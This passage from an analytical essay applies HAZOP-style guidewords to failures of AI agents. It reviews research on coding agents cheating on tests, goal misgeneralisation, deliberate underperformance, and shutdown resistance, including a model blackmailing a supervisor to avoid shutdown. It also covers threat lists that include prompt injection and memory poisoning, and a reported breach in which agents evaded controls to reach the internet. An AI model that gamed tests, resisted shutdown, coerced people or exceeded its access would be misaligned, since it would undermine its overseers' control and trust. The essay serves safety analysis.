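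Removing the request to pass the tests hardly helped, since both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest instruction told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain why the test was wrong, and not tailor the code to it. With that instruction, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent of the tasks and o3 on 33 per cent. These models therefore did much better when told what to do if the objective and the tests conflicted than when only given the right objective. Ghosh found a similar effect in a newer model, Sonnet 5.5. On 60 tasks where one test had a wrong answer, a sentence telling the model not to write special cases for tests cut its cheating from 22 tasks to one.

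Limits on scope have a similar effect. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the instruction stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeded its authority in 17.1 per cent of cases without this statement and in none with it. Qu thinks that agents given an explicit statement match their actions to its text instead of working out the limits themselves. So the shop's agent might avoid deploying because the developer mentioned it, but still delete an old database that nobody mentioned.

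A change to one attribute of the instruction can also affect another. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to end a task and refer it to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, although the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the grid, that option belongs under stopping and the cheating under the objective.

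## Are the resulting failures only specification gaming?

Some of the failures in the shop example are specification gaming, and for those, applying the guidewords mostly reproduces what researchers already know. The clearest case is the agent that passes the tests by making delivery free on orders of exactly £50, £60 and £80, without fixing the fault. But an AI agent can also fail when its objective is correct, and the same guideword can describe both kinds of failure.

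### The case for calling them all specification gaming

A deviation and an instance of specification gaming are both differences between what the designers intended and what the system does. On this view, a guideword only labels how the behaviour differs from the intention, and the grid adds labels to the existing category of specification gaming.

The usual definition of specification gaming is broad enough to support this. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over. In another, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. A bug in the simulator made this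 possible. They count this as misspecification too, because the designers had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. If wrong assumptions count, it is hard to think of a failure that doesn't come from some part of the specification.

Other researchers use the terms even more broadly. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, divide reward hacking into six categories. One is "objective misalignment", which they describe as a systematic deviation from intended behaviour and detect by looking for unusual sequences of actions. Almost any deviation in a HAZOP worksheet would fit this description.

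*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result that designers can in principle make any desired behaviour optimal by choosing the right reward function. So whatever an agent does wrong, a better reward function would have made the right behaviour score higher.

However, a system does not always learn the behaviour that its reward makes optimal. The broad definition also makes the claim true but uninformative, because a developer can no longer tell from it whether to change the reward, the training examples or something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats wrong goals learned from a correct specification as a separate problem. Krakovna and three others who wrote the 2020 post also helped to write this paper.

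### Four things that can come apart

The argument for "yes" compares only the intention with the behaviour. Two more things lie between them.

| | Meaning | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the developers want | Code that follows the delivery rule |
| Specified objective | What they write down, measure or reward | The three failing tests pass |
| Learned goal | What the system pursues as a result of its training | Possibly "make any failing test pass" |
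| Displayed behaviour | What people can see the system do | The changed code and the report |

Specification gaming requires a gap between the intended goal and the specified objective, which can be called the specification gap. Goal misgeneralisation involves a learning gap, between the specified objective and the learned goal. Concealment and deliberate underperformance involve a display gap, between what people see and what the system is pursuing or able to do.

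The learned goal is the hardest of the four to identify, since nobody can observe it directly. Shah and colleagues therefore define goals through behaviour. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. This definition works for an agent that openly pursues the wrong goal. It is less useful for an agent that hides its goal, because its behaviour is consistent with the goal it pretends to have until somebody finds a situation in which it acts differently.

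Language-model agents also have more than one specified objective, one from training and another from the user's instruction. The coding agents that Zhong and colleagues studied sometimes edited the tests even though the instruction forbade it. This is specification gaming if the objective is the number of tests passed, but disobedience if the objective is the instruction, because the agent didn't follow even its literal wording. A team that uses the term "specification gaming" should say which objective it means.

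### When a proxy reward is hackable

Formal definitions of reward hacking concern the specification gap, because they compare a true reward, which measures what the developers want, with the proxy reward the developers use in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the true reward as unobserved and says that developers build proxies from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks.

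Skalse and colleagues ask when improving the proxy could make things worse. A policy is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and *J*(*π*) is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, such that:

*J*proxy(*π*) < *J*proxy(*π*′) and *J*true(*π*) > *J*true(*π*′)

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

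Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The table compares two proxies, one that rewards cleaning only the attic and one that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
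| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 2 to 1. The other proxy ignores the kitchen but is still unhackable, since no switch between sets of rooms raises it while lowering the true reward.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it earns 0.9 from the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.9 in true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and nothing else, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, once all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward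 does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable, which seems to favour the answer "yes", although Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They also admit that their definition may be too strict, because it covers every pair of policies, even pairs that training would never lead an agent to compare. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

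*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

The cleaning robot's proxy is hackable under one definition but not the other. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy gives 1 point for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but lower on true reward (2.5 against 3), so Skalse and colleagues call the proxy hackable. But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also best for the owner, so the proxy is not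 hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

Both definitions concern the reward, not the goal that an agent has learned. An agent that learned to pursue something other than its reward can fail even if the proxy reward is perfect.

### Errors in the reward

The charge that guidewords restate known problems is strongest when a team applies them to a reward function. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had already sorted reward errors into three types without using guidewords. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents by the true reward. The table adds the nearest guideword to each type.

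| Type of error | What is wrong | Example | Nearest guideword | Proxies that led to low true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations have the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Less, more | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the same concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | Other than | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The measure covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed counts only near a junction | Part of | 1 of 1 |

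In one traffic task, cars had to join a busy main road from a slip road. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small models let the cars join, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger models stopped the cars on the slip road, which kept the main road moving and raised the average speed but left the people in those cars stuck. In four of the nine cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly like this once its model reached a certain size.

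A team that applied "less", "other than" and "part of" to the reward would arrive at much the same list. The guidewords divide the ontological errors more finely. One COVID proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, which is a case of "part of", and one Riverraid proxy adds a penalty for shooting, which is a case of "as well as". But the finer division doesn't reveal a new type of error, or which errors matter. The shooting penalty did no harm, because agents with larger models flew more skilfully and collected points by surviving for longer.

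### A reward with the wrong sign

"Reverse" doesn't clearly fit any of Pan and colleagues' three types, and it describes an accident that happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an early attempt to train language models on human ratings. People compared continuations of a text, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the language model was then trained to write continuations that the second model scored highly.

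While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model got the highest reward for the text people liked least. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model's writing close to natural language, so the model still wrote fluently. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

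The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop production, would have let any rater halt the training.

The error belongs to the specification gap, because the code rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted. There was no learning gap, since the model learned the flipped objective very well. It is an odd case of specification gaming, though, because the model exploited no loophole and the researchers introduced the error while implementing a sound design. A commenter on DeepMind's *Specification gaming* makes a similar distinction between specifying a task in the design and specifying it in the implementation. Design and implementation errors also need different remedies. Better ideas about what to reward would not have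 prevented this accident, but scoring one good text and one bad text before training might have.

A HAZOP team that applied "reverse" to the reward would have found this deviation quickly. The team might still have misjudged the consequence, because someone considering only the sign of the reward would expect gibberish, which is useless but fairly harmless.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports the first experimental demonstration of a learning gap. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a computer game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

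When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a fair measurement needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for the baseline. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

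Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results, but such a small change to training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The mouse kept using the location as its guide even when they spread the cheese over a small area of that corner, and stopped only when the area was quite large.

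The 2 per cent remedy changes the training levels, which Krakovna and colleagues could argue were part of the specification. But the reward for the coin was already right, so a developer who treated the failure as a reward error would have changed the reward instead of the levels.

The next table shows other cases of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues studied the coin and chest cases, and Shah and colleagues studied the other three. The guidewords are added here as an illustration.

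| What the system was meant to do | What it did in a new situation | Guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | It ran to the right-hand end of the level | Other than |
| Open chests, each of which uses up a key | It collected all the keys, though there were twice as many as it could use | More |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone | More |
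| Work out a sum, asking only for unknown values | It asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer | As well as |
| Visit coloured spheres in the rewarded order | It copied a partner that visited them in the wrong order | Before |

So one mechanism produces deviations under four guidewords. In the apples example, the researchers had trained the agent on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, solved the problem.

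The spheres example also shows why a competent agent with the wrong goal can be worse than a broken one. When Shah and colleagues turned that agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which would usually earn a reward of about zero. With a misleading partner, it followed the partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.

### Less ability than the system has

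If the shop's agent deliberately shows less ability than it has, the display gap is the cause, and a better objective may not help. But the developer first has to determine whether the agent is holding back or lacks the ability.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define capability in a way the developer can test. A model is capable of a task if a better prompt or a little further training gets it to do the task well quickly compared with a model learning the task from scratch. Suppose the shop's agent repairs two in ten faults of a certain type. If it repairs nine in ten after a few worked examples, it probably had the ability already.

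Even so, the test doesn't show that the agent underperformed on purpose. It may have misunderstood what the developer wanted, or training may have taught it to give up early on that type of task. The evidence for deliberate underperformance would be stronger if the agent did badly when a good result had some consequence for it, such as further training, but did well on equally hard tasks without that consequence. The guideword "less" helps the team identify the behaviour, but the team has to design this comparison itself.

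The Claude models in Ghosh's study disclosed their special cases when he asked, so a habit of working without comment explains their earlier silence better than an intention to deceive does.

### Refusing to shut down

An agent that keeps working after being asked to stop falls under the guidewords "no" or "late", applied to stopping. Researchers disagree about why models do this, and the behaviour belongs in a different gap depending on the explanation.

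The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

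Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the request should take priority over any other instruction.

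In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same set-up and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a general drive to preserve themselves, this news should have made them resist more.

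DeepMind attributes the failure to the specification gap. The researchers wanted a model that would stop, but the instructions clearly asked only for answers to maths problems.

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* disputes this, suggesting that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but does not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. On this view, clear instructions suppress a tendency that is still there, and researchers should measure how strong it becomes as developers train models on longer tasks. A reply distinguishes avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task from general self-preservation, for which its writer sees little additional evidence here.

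A formal result by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, shows how the narrow version could work. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the probability that somebody presses it is 0.5, so the agent's expected value is 0.5. If it interferes, the probability falls to 0.1 and its expected value rises to 0.9. An agent that cares only about the outcome, and not about whether it interfered, will interfere. It doesn't need to value its own survival, and it may have learned exactly the goal it was given. The assumption that it doesn't mind interfering can be disputed, though, and some proposed solutions rely on it being false.

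The results with clearer instructions cannot show which side is right, because both sides expect such instructions to reduce resistance. A better test would be to let a model finish its task and then ask it to shut down. Resistance at that point would be evidence of a general drive for self-preservation, since completing the task would no longer be a reason to resist.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task in which no serious harm was at stake. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other 12 models might be evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for models that were told to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

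An explanation that fits the maths problems may not fit other cases in the same cell. Thorstad also describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Failing to notice that one instruction has priority over another is not enough to explain blackmail.

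### One cell, several causes

Guidewords describe the form of a deviation and leave its cause open. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) instead sorts harmful behaviour by cause, and in its examples one kind of harm can have several causes. In one case, an agent leaks personal details because a software update connected its data-export tool to the wrong function. In another, an agent in a busy hospital uploads patient records to an outside service because it wants to work faster. A HAZOP team could record both leaks under the guideword "as well as", applied to the data shared, even though the first needs a software repair and the second needs a change to the agent or its permissions.

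The faulty export tool also falls outside all three gaps, because nothing was wrong with the agent's goal. The table applies the same reasoning to invented causes of a shop agent's failure to stop when the developer asks.

| Possible cause | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction asks for a finished repair and doesn't say that a request to stop comes first | Specification gap | State the priority in the instruction |
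| In training, every session ran to the end, so the agent learned to finish whatever it starts | Learning gap | Include interrupted sessions in training |
| The agent reports that it has stopped but carries on out of sight | Display gap | Check the running processes and cut off access from outside |
| The request never reaches the agent | The surrounding software | Repair the connection |

These failures need different remedies. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents in realistic situations without malicious requests, and found that safety instructions and guardrails were unreliable or had limited effect. Adding a sentence to the prompt may therefore fix the failures on the maths problems but not those in other settings.

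A HAZOP team can record all these causes in its worksheet, but the guideword "no" prompts it only to notice that the agent has not stopped. If the team writes down only "unclear instruction", it will recommend a clearer instruction, which will not help if the agent never received the request.

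## Does it find failures that threat lists miss?

A threat list is a published set of AI failure types compiled from expert judgement, past incidents or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The grid for the shop's agent contains a few behaviours, mainly to do with stopping, timing and deliberate underperformance, that three such lists omit or mention only in passing. But researchers already knew about these behaviours, and the lists contain many more failures that the grid doesn't suggest.

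These results come from a rough comparison, made here as an illustration. A reliable answer would need an experiment.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers could give several teams the same AI agent, the same documents about it and the same number of hours. Some teams would use guidewords, some would use a threat list, and some would use neither. The last group matters because people who spend half a day thinking about an agent may find failures whatever method they use.

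The test would also need some safeguards:

- The researchers fix the attributes, the guidewords and the rules for merging cells before they look at any threat list. Otherwise they could add an attribute for each failure on the list and then claim that the grid found it.
- Each method has several teams, which work independently and have similar experience. Guiochet's robot studies suggest that results can depend heavily on the analyst.
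- The people who judge the results don't know which team wrote which entry.
- Somebody then checks whether the agent really does what the teams predicted.

Without the last step, the method that produces the most phrases would score highest. Suppose that after checking, the guideword teams have 12 confirmed failures and the threat-list teams have 14, with nine in common. The guideword teams found three failures that the threat-list teams missed, and missed five that the threat-list teams found.

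None of the guideword studies described so far meets these conditions. Guiochet's comparison with a workshop comes closest, but the two sides didn't work from the same diagrams.

Related evidence comes from a different method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how the people and programs that control a system could let it become unsafe. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that it can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

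*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a method for AI agents that looks more like a HAZOP grid. An organisation pairs each of 20 elements of its system, such as the agent's memory or its ability to run code, with three sources of failure: the agent itself, manipulation by an outsider, and a tool malfunction. The organisation then asks what harm each of the 60 pairs could cause. As in HAZOP, some pairs make no sense.

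Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. That makes the final list more credible, but it removes any failure that nobody has seen yet, which is the kind a test of guidewords would be meant to find. The method also groups misalignment, unreliability and poor performance as a single failure mode, whereas guidewords would divide them further.

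### Where the three lists came from

The oldest of the three lists is from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they surveyed 170 papers. They define an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, which is close to HAZOP's idea of a deviation from design intent. They sort their five problems by where the process went wrong, and illustrate them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

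| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it can't see it |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
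| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor as if it were an office |

The second list comes from Microsoft's red team. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the team catalogued failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, asked colleagues across the company to check the list, and interviewed outside developers. The full list, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, has 27 entries. They describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering technique, so comparing their list with a HAZOP grid tests one systematic method against another, not against intuition.

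The third list comes from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government. The list's six entries all concern groups of AI agents under one organisation's control.

Neither of the two newer lists is presented as complete. Bryan and colleagues leave out general weaknesses of language models unless using the models in agents adds something new. Reid and colleagues mostly set deception aside because they thought in 2025 that organisations faced more risk from unreliable agents than from scheming ones. If a failure is missing from a list, the writers may therefore have known about it and chosen to leave it out.

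### List entries that no cell suggests

The comparison uses the 21 meaningful cells already filled in for the shop's agent. It excludes the 41 unfilled cells, because anyone who completed them after reading the threat lists could tailor them to match the entries.

An entry matches a cell if its definition describes an agent departing from the intention in the same way as the cell, whatever the cause. Matches with "other than" have their own column because that guideword fits almost anything.

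| List | Entries | Match a specific cell | Match only "other than" | Match no cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Bryan and colleagues | 27 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| Reid and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 1 | 25 |

About two thirds of the entries have no match. The 25 fall into three groups:

- Fourteen name a cause instead of a behaviour. Nine of these are ways for an attacker to take control, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. Two are faults in the surrounding system, such as permissions that are too wide. The other three are scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift.
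- Six lie outside the six attributes, mostly because they concern effects on people. One is a user's unhealthy attachment to an agent, and another is an organisation forgetting how to do work that it has handed over.
- Five arise only among several agents.

A HAZOP team might still find some of the 14 causes when it fills in the "causes" column. For example, a team that asks why the agent deployed the code might think of a malicious instruction in a file. But the guideword doesn't suggest that cause, so someone on the team would have to know about such attacks.

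The most serious gap is prompt injection, in which an agent reads a document or web page and obeys an instruction hidden in it. Bryan and colleagues call this potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, but no cell leads to it because none of the six attributes covers what the agent reads. If the team had included "information read" as an attribute, the guideword "as well as" would have led fairly directly to a document that contains an instruction as well as data.

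The same list gives five agent abilities where failures are likely: acting autonomously, observing the environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. The grid has no attribute for observing, remembering or working with others. As with Chambers's "model confidence", adding an attribute may help more than adding a guideword.

A different rule would change the totals. Bryan and colleagues give a sample scenario for each entry, and counting these would add at least four matches. For example, in their scenario for a poisoned memory, an agent sends an extra copy of every email to an attacker, which is the guideword "as well as" applied to scope. A stricter analyst might remove matches where the list describes an attack and the cell describes an agent going wrong by itself.

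### Cells that no entry covers

The next table reverses the comparison and gives the closest entry for each of the 21 cells.

| Best match on the lists | Cells | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own behaviour (10 cells) | "More" and "as well as" + objective; "as well as" + scope | Excessive agency |
| | "Part of" and "reverse" + objective | Reward hacking |
| | "More" + scope | Negative side effects; putting the objective ahead of safety |
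| | "As well as" + resources | Insufficient isolation |
| | "Part of" + report | Insufficient transparency; too little information for meaningful consent |
| | "As well as" and "before" + report | Hallucinations |
| "Other than" (2 cells) | "Other than" + objective; "other than" + scope | Misinterpretation of instructions |
| Only an attack, or a group of agents (6 cells) | "No", "less" and "before" + objective | Manipulation of the agent's workflow |
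| | "More" + resources | Resource exhaustion |
| | "Before" + resources | Bypassing human approval |
| | "Less" + ability | Mixed motives |
| None (3 cells) | "Part of", "reverse" and "late" + stopping | None |

The lists cover 18 of the 21 cells, six of them only weakly. They give little coverage to timing, order and underperformance. Four cells use a guideword for time or order, but only the entry on workflow manipulation deals with the order of an agent's actions in its definition. In that entry, an attacker changes the order or makes the agent finish early. None of the lists includes an agent that edits the code before it understands the fault when nobody is attacking it.

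Reid and colleagues mention underperformance only in their entry on mixed motives, where an agent may shirk by doing little and benefiting from others' work. The shop's agent works alone, so it would need some other reason to do less than it could.

None of the 38 entries covers an agent that keeps going after someone tells it to stop, or that undoes a correction. A developer who used the lists as a checklist would not be reminded to test for this, although the test takes little effort. Microsoft recommends using its list while designing an agent, so the omission could matter in practice.

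However, these failures were already known. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown while discussing side effects, call it an interesting problem in its own right and refer to earlier work on it, though they don't include it among their five problems. Schlatter and colleagues had also studied shutdown resistance, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* covers agents that act too soon.

It is also doubtful how much the guidewords contributed. The grid includes cells about stopping because "stopping and acceptance of correction" was one of the six attributes, and anyone who has read about the shutdown problem would think to include it. Applying the guidewords then divided the topic into stopping only partly, stopping late and reversing a correction. That division is useful for writing tests, but the main idea was already in the list of attributes.

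### Microsoft's additions in 2026

Another check is to look at lists that their writers later extended, because the additions show what they missed at first. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of red-teaming deployed agents. Microsoft says this work confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures it had not anticipated.

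The grid does badly on these seven:

| Addition | Match in the grid |
|---|---|
| Compromised plugins or other outside components | None |
| Goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | "Other than" + objective |
| One agent claiming false authority to another | None |
| Instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen | None |
| Misleading material placed early in a session | None |
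| Abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools | None |
| Disclosure of how the agent works internally | None |

The last row is debatable. "As well as" applied to the report could suggest that the agent includes something it should keep private. But that cell already contains a different deviation, an invented test run, and adding a second reading after seeing Microsoft's list would be cheating.

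This result partly reflects what Microsoft was looking for. Its red team attacks systems, so nearly all the additions describe something an attacker does, and none describes an agent developing a wrong goal by itself. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the grid works for security than of how well it finds misalignment. It also confirms that the grid needs an attribute for what the agent reads, since at least five of the seven additions involve the agent taking in harmful instructions or misleading information.

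### Several agents at once

The grid clearly doesn't cover failures caused by agents affecting each other, which make up five of the six entries from Reid and colleagues. In one example, a shop has separate agents for forecasting, stock and prices. The forecasting agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders a huge number of them on the assumption that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent to profit from the surge. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

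All three agents did what their designers intended, so a HAZOP team that treated each one as a separate node could go through every cell without finding a deviation.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, define failures of this kind more precisely. They start with an operation, such as paying compensation to customers, and a property *φ* that the operation must preserve, such as a limit on the total paid to each customer. Let *τ* be the record of everything the agents did, and *K* the organisation's rules and facts. Then:

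*φ*(*τ*, *K*) = 1 if the property still holds at the point that matters, and 0 if it doesn't

Before calling a violation an interaction failure, the investigator has to find a value of 0 and also identify where the agents' work met, show how that contributed to the violation, and cite the steps in the record that prove it.

Suppose the limit is £100 per customer, and three agents may each pay up to £40 without asking. A customer who complains to all three receives £120. Each payment is within the agent's own limit, but *φ* is 0. The customer is happy and the service task is complete, so a check that the agents finished their work would show nothing wrong.

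Ma and colleagues list 13 risks of this type. In one, several agents appear to confirm a claim independently when they all got it from the same source. In a second, each agent assumes that another has done the checking.

A team can use guidewords to find the compensation problem if it chooses a larger node. If the node is the whole complaints service and the design intent includes the £100 limit, applying "more" to compensation identifies the problem. But the team has to remember the shared limit when it writes the intent. The work also grows quickly if the team examines the agents in pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, which is 2,970 cells at 66 cells per pair.

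A team that studied only the exchanges between agents would still miss some failures. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, built on the same language model, that all overlook the same new type of fraud. This can happen without the agents exchanging any messages.

### Classifying failures reported in 2026

Three reports from 2026 show how the cells relate to failures that companies have described first-hand.

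OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is about a breach in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

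Also in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured and paused access. It restored limited access after adding tests, monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and more control for users.

The third report, Microsoft's account of its red-teaming, describes deliberate tests rather than accidents. The weakness its testers exploited most consistently was human approval, the step where a person should agree to an action before the agent takes it.

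| Report | Failure in general terms | Closest cell | What the cell leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Agents used access that nobody had given them and acted on another company's systems | "As well as" + resources; "as well as" + scope | The agents communicated through unauthorised channels |
| Long-running model | Persistence gave the model more opportunities for unwanted actions | "More" + effort | Which unwanted actions would follow |
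| Microsoft's red team | Actions went ahead without meaningful approval | "Before" + resources | Some attacks used a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review |

The second row is a reason to change the grid. In the original sorting, "more" applied to effort counted as a duplicate of "more" applied to resources, because an agent that takes too many steps was assumed only to waste computing time. OpenAI's experience suggests that excessive effort is a separate problem, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to do something its users don't want.

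The Hugging Face breach also involved more than one agent, and a grid for a single agent has no cell for how agents work together. An analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood focuses on how the agents in the breach did so, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The grid also leaves out failures by the people around the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that OpenAI's product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the tested models were running with reduced safeguards. A full HAZOP study might have caught this problem when the team recorded the safeguards for each deviation.

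Classifying an incident after it has happened proves very little, though, because an analyst who already knows what happened can always find a guideword and parameter that fit. The breach would also fit "more" applied to scope, or "other than" applied to the objective.

Establishing a failure's cause is harder than assigning the failure to a cell. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the information an investigator needs, such as the agent's written reasoning and activity logs.

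The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, with a 37-page report from OpenAI and 91 pages from METR and Redwood, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the breach, so the independent analysis doesn't cover when the behaviour began.

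Incidents would be better evidence if a team published its completed grid and other people classified the incidents that happened afterwards. They could also classify some invented incidents without knowing which were real. If the invented ones fit into cells just as easily, the cells would be too broad for a match to count as evidence.

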